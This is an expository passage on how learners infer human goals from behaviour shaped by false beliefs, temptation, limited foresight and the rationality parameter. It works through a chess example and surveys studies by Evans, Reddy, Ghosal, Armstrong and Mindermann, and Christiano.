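A robot's success at a task can't show whether it has understood a demonstration, because better aim and grasping also raise the score. An older test, the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), separates the inference from the action, using animations based on experiments with infants. A model watches a simple shape move around a small grid several times and then rates how surprising its next movement is. In some animations, an obstacle that had forced the shape to detour disappears. The model should then rate the old detour as more surprising than a direct path, just as infants were more surprised when the circle jumped over nothing.

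The neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested did not reason as infants do. In 2022, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported nearly perfect accuracy on most of the tasks with a Bayesian program that infers the shape's goal and how efficiently it tends to move. The program had an explicit model of goals and planning, while the networks had to learn one from examples. A similar test for robots that learn from video could use pairs of clips that show the same hand movement and gaze, with an object blocking the person's way in only one clip. A robot that accounted for this difference would move the object in its own kitchen after one clip but not the other.

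## Learning human goals from people with limited knowledge and reasoning

A chess player captures a pawn with her queen. Two moves later her opponent traps the queen, and she loses the game. Nothing prevented her from making a safer move, so a learner that only looks for physical constraints may conclude that she wanted to lose. Most people would assume that she hadn't seen the trap. Her limited foresight explains the capture much as the blanket explains the head touch, but the learner can't directly observe how far ahead she was thinking.

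### A losing move in numbers

Chess players measure an advantage in pawns, and a queen is worth about nine. Suppose a player considers three moves. A quiet move keeps the game level (0). Capturing a pawn puts her one pawn ahead, but she later loses her queen (−8). The third move leaves her queen where her opponent can take it immediately (−9). If she looks no further than her opponent's next reply, she sees that she wins a pawn but not that she later loses her queen, so the capture seems to be worth +1.

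An observer thinks there is a 1% chance that she wants to lose, in which case every value changes sign. With beta at 1, the Boltzmann formula and Bayes' rule give:

| What the observer assumes | Chance of the capture if she wants to win | Chance of the capture if she wants to lose | Probability that she wants to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw the trap | 0.03% | 27% | 89% |
| She looked one reply ahead | 73% | 0.005% | Less than 0.0001% |

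The same move supports opposite conclusions depending on whether the player can see the trap. If she can't, the capture is strong evidence that she wants to win, because a short-sighted player who wanted to lose would have given her queen away.

This player noticed the capture but misjudged it, so all three options stay in the sum, and the capture has the wrong value. If she had never noticed a move, we would leave it out of the sum, just as we leave out using a hand when the demonstrator's hands are full.

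An observer who wrongly assumes that she saw the trap could allow for mistakes by lowering beta. At a beta of 0.1, the probability that she wants to lose is only 1.6%. But her move still misleads the observer in this example, because it raises that probability at every beta above zero. If she falls into the same kind of trap in twenty games, the probability rises above 99%, because beta allows only for scattered errors.

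### False beliefs and temptation

One solution is to describe the limits explicitly and infer them along with the goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict her smoking well and still be wrong about what she values.

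The simulated people choose what is best according to their own beliefs, which may be false. They may also discount the future *hyperbolically*, dividing each reward by 1 plus a constant times the delay. If the constant is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44. The person then plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 once the 30 days have passed.

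Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee such a change of mind from those who don't. For example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop near the café and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to another branch nearer her starting point. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A learner that models only random error has to attribute both routes to it.

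If Beth's detour also leads towards a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wants noodles and doesn't know the shop is closed. The program keeps both explanations, and the more certain Beth was that the shop was open, the more strongly it treats the detour as evidence that she likes noodles.

In another example, a person eats doughnuts on two trips and goes to the café on one. The program gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, while a version that doesn't model temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. The program is still quite uncertain about her tastes, but it doesn't infer them simply by counting her visits.

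Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. Participants gave their highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth. They had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café, which made temptation a natural explanation. Alice and Beth were fictional, so nobody could check what they really wanted. The experiment is evidence that the program interprets behaviour as people do, but not that those interpretations are correct.

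### Mistaken beliefs about a machine

Some false beliefs are about what an action will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studied people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners often crash, and they seem to play as if gravity were weaker than it is. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program that assumed they understood the physics could infer that they liked crashing.

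Their method searches for a version of the physics in which the player's commands would make sense. It first uses the player's commands on tasks with known goals, here nine landing sites, and adjusts the assumed physics until those commands look close to optimal. It can then help the player without being told the goal. When she fires a thruster, the program computes where she expects the craft to go and issues the command that will actually take it there.

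Twelve people played with and without this help. They landed significantly more often with it and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions also rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The inferred physics ran more slowly than the real game, which fits the impression that players underestimated the forces.

However, the help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%. A slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity, and the study didn't test slowing the craft in some other way. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The program can't distinguish that from a false belief, though it could give the same help in both cases.

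The known goals are essential. In a simulated grid, a program that had to infer rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that had learned the beliefs from tasks with known goals. Even with a known goal, a single task is not enough, because any command makes sense if the player expected it to lead straight to the target. Watching her on several tasks rules this out, since one set of beliefs has to explain her commands in all of them.

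### Fitting one number to many weaknesses

A designer who can't list a person's limits may hope that the rationality parameter, beta, will account for them. Many systems set beta to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether it is better to measure beta. They gave simulated people four known reward functions, collected five responses for each and chose the beta that best fit the responses. They then used this beta to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses.

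The experiments covered people with systematic biases as well as people who made random errors. Fitting beta improved what the learner inferred from people who neglected the future and from people who cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of a good outcome. Even where fitting beta helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

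The method had two problems. The best beta for an optimist depended on what the optimist wanted, so a value measured on one task was wrong for the next. For extremely short-sighted people, beta was stable and the model predicted their behaviour well, but it did so about equally well under all the reward functions the researchers sampled. Checking the predictions alone would not have revealed this second problem.

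An estimate of beta that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. If she never makes mistakes, her true reward function remains among the best explanations at any beta. They therefore recommend erring on the low side, which slows learning but makes the learner less likely to treat a mistake as a preference.

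In another test of the method, seven people gave demonstrations in a grid with slippery controls. Fitting beta improved what the learner inferred from these demonstrations. It made little difference when people only had to choose between two routes, because they nearly always chose well. The improvement is encouraging, but there is very little data, and the experimenters assigned each person's goal.

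### People who are still learning

The methods so far assume that a person's limits stay the same, but a beginner's limits change, and many people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries several kinds of film before deciding that she likes thrillers best. It examines what an observer can eventually learn from seeing what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

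The answer depends on how she learns. She might be a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss compared with always choosing the best film shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find her favourite genre by assuming that she likes only what she watched last. On a scale where the best and worst films differ by one unit, recommendations based on this rule lose at most one unit more in total than her own choices do.

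But the observer can't learn how much she likes the other genres. Suppose she watches thrillers every night from the start. She may like all genres equally or like only thrillers. She has no regret in either case, so the observer can't tell from her behaviour which is true, however long she goes on. The observer would need to know this if the service ran out of thrillers.

Now suppose she keeps choosing less-preferred films at the rates the Boltzmann model predicts, while her estimates of what she likes converge on the truth. The observer can then infer the differences in value between genres from how often she chooses each one. If her choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% westerns, and beta is 1, thrillers are worth 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero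 as long as she keeps choosing every genre often enough, and her early mistakes gradually stop mattering.

A viewer who makes more mistakes reveals more, because an observer can learn how she ranks her second and third choices only when she picks them. The guarantee also depends on the strong assumption that she eventually learns what she likes, whereas the chess player who falls for the same trap for twenty years never learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people's limited reasoning doesn't fit the Boltzmann model, and they leave more realistic learners for later work. They also leave open whether an observer can learn to predict the viewer's choice probabilities at a similar rate.

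### The same behaviour from opposite goals

All these methods assume something about how people fall short of acting optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without such assumptions. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, whatever process turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The learner has to infer both parts from behaviour alone.

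They make this as easy as possible by supposing that the learner already knows what she would do in every situation. For the chess player, that means knowing her move in every position. Even then, very different explanations fit her perfectly:

| How she chooses moves | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She tries to get what she wants, with ordinary human errors | To win |
| She does the exact reverse, with the same errors | To lose |
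| She always does what she wants most at that moment | To make exactly the moves she makes |
| She always does what she wants least at that moment | To avoid exactly the moves she makes |
| She follows a fixed rule that ignores what she wants | Nothing |

In the second row, the reward function and the planner both change sign, which cancels out. Likewise, a perfectly rational player with some reward function would make the same moves as a perfectly anti-rational player with its negative. Since every row predicts the same move in every position, watching more games can't show which row is correct. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner can often narrow down the reward function by watching a rational agent in new environments.

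Any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is strange enough, so a learner that chooses a policy without ruling out any reward functions risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that for every policy there is some reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half of the worst possible regret.

### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

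Scientists usually deal with strange explanations that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference makes the problem worse when learning human goals. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Any explanation that reproduces the player's moves contains enough information to calculate them, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the moves. The explanation in the last row of the table is almost that short, since it adds to a description of her moves only that she wants nothing. The third row adds only that she wants to make those moves, and the fourth also adds a couple of minus signs. The second row reverses the ordinary explanation by adding only two minus signs, so we can't reliably use simplicity to determine whether she wants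 to win or lose.

The explanation that a player wants to win is not necessarily simpler than the explanation that she wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. The rule doesn't have to list her thousands of moves, because it can calculate each one by simulating a player who wants to win and makes human errors. Any shortcut that makes the first explanation compact can also be used in the second.

The ordinary explanation also needs a lot of detail to specify which moves were mistakes and how serious they were. For example, experiments have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods. A sensible account of a shopper has to separate this effect from how much she likes the goods. It also has to allow for differences between goods, since the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Under the usual simplicity prior, each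 extra bit needed to describe an explanation halves its probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but call it a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But designing that language would require already knowing which explanation is sensible. The part about reversed goals doesn't rely on the conjecture and needs only a language in which a minus sign is easy to write.

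People nevertheless interpret each other constantly, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. The chess player's goal may still be knowable under their result, but a learner needs some of these assumptions before it can begin to infer that goal.

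### Unlimited data and the model of mistakes

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a measure of simplicity. In his "easy goal inference problem", a learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

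More data makes a model of behaviour more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the chess player would reproduce her blunders. To play for her and do better than she does, a program needs a model of her mistakes to identify which parts of her play to leave out. Christiano calls this model "the main affair". We can't judge it by its accuracy, because every row of the table is equally accurate.

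This difficulty is easy to miss in chess, because the rules define winning and anyone can look up whether a move was good. Christiano accepts that inference from behaviour works in narrow domains like this, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of error is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another. He doubts that such inference will work for designing a city or running a company. A city has no agreed score, so a planner's unusual decision may be either an error or a sign of what she values.

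He also suspects that a better understanding of the brain may not answer the question. Evolution shaped human decision-making to favour reproduction, so the most principled account of what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their goals. Cognitive science might show that the question has no well-defined answer. If so, a person's goals would partly depend on how she resolves her internal conflicts, and no learner could infer them from her past behaviour.

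### Assumptions that make the inference possible

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result makes the problem hopeless. There are many possible starting points between assuming only simplicity and assuming that people are rational apart from random error, and most practical methods use one of them.

Designers can begin with partial knowledge of human limits. Evans and colleagues model temptation, for example, and Reddy and colleagues model mistaken beliefs about physics. This approach assumes that the person's real limit is among those in the model. It usually also requires some tasks where the goal is known, so that the learner can measure the limit separately. Experimenters can create such a task by telling a player where to land a spacecraft, but they can't assign someone a set of values for choosing a career and watch how she acts on them.

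A learner can also collect several kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons between options. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that the learner gained more information from comparisons than from demonstrations when people made many errors, even if people were equally unreliable at both. An error-prone person may demonstrate a route that reveals almost nothing about her goal. When asking for a comparison, the learner can choose two routes whose ranking depends on which of the remaining possible goals she has. The chess player may be unable to find a good move, but she can say whether she would rather have won or lost.

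This reply assumes that the learner knows how each kind of feedback relates to what she wants. Her answers are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them. A player who wanted the opposite, and systematically said the opposite of what she wanted, would give the same answer. The learner can reasonably assume that people usually mean what they say, but this is still an assumption, and people don't always answer consistently. Even the order of the questions can affect how they describe their values.

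Merker and colleagues' robot, which names a feature and asks for more demonstrations, shows how much such assumptions can contribute. When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named feature extra weight, on the assumption that people were now attending to it. The new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 with this weighting but made it worse by 0.017 without it. When the researchers applied the weighting to the other ways of asking as well, they found no significant difference between the ways of asking.

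So the benefit came largely from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The explanation justifies that interpretation because most people reported focusing on the feature it named. When the robot showed them what it had learned, they often misidentified the problem. However, the explanation did not make the work feel easier. Only 5 of the 12 participants preferred it, and 5 preferred to see the robot's own attempt.

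Observing a person in different situations can also help infer her goal. If a chess player makes a capture that leads into a trap, someone could give her more time or point out the trap. If she then takes the move back, the capture was probably a mistake. This assumes that her goal stays the same and that more information or thought brings her choices closer to it. The assumption is convincing in chess, but less so for a smoker who enjoys a cigarette in the evening and regrets it in the morning. Watching the smoker at both times reveals the conflict but not which judgement to follow.

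Finally, the learner can remain uncertain about the goal and act cautiously. This assumes that the true goal is among those it considers and that some available action is acceptable under all the likely ones. It also requires other assumptions that make the reverse of the true goal improbable. If the learner assigns equal probability to a reward function and its negative, the two average to zero for every action, so it has no basis for choosing one.

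### Mistakes taken for wishes and wishes taken for mistakes

A system that assumes people want whatever they choose can make their problems worse. It would supply the smoker with cigarettes and send Alice to the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues mention social networks that select posts based on users' past choices. If some of those choices were lapses, the network will show users more of what they were trying to avoid, and it will treat further lapses as confirmation that they want it.

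The opposite error is to dismiss a real wish as a mistake. Someone who eats doughnuts on two trips out of three may simply like doughnuts. Even if the program's 59% is right, a system that always steers such people to the café will be wrong about two in five of them. A lunar lander that slows down to match a beginner's expectations may annoy a player who enjoys falling fast. A system that makes this error is hard to correct, because it can treat a person's objections as more evidence of poor judgement.

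The filter in Merker and colleagues' simulations carries a smaller risk of the same kind. To avoid asking about trivial things, the robot uses a language model to judge which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and ignores the rest. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it is probably right for most people carrying coffee past a fork. But the robot would never ask about the fork, even if a particular person cared about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters and only then request demonstrations.

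The chess player's capture can be misread in both ways. Suppose she is a strong player and her opponent is her six-year-old son. She may want him to win without noticing that she let him, and a capture that looks greedy would hide this. An observer who is certain that she only looks one reply ahead will put the probability that she wants to lose at less than one in a million. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that she sees the trap and an even chance that she wants to lose will raise the second estimate to 77% after the capture. A chess program that corrected her move automatically would spoil the game, but it could let her decide by quietly offering to take the move back.
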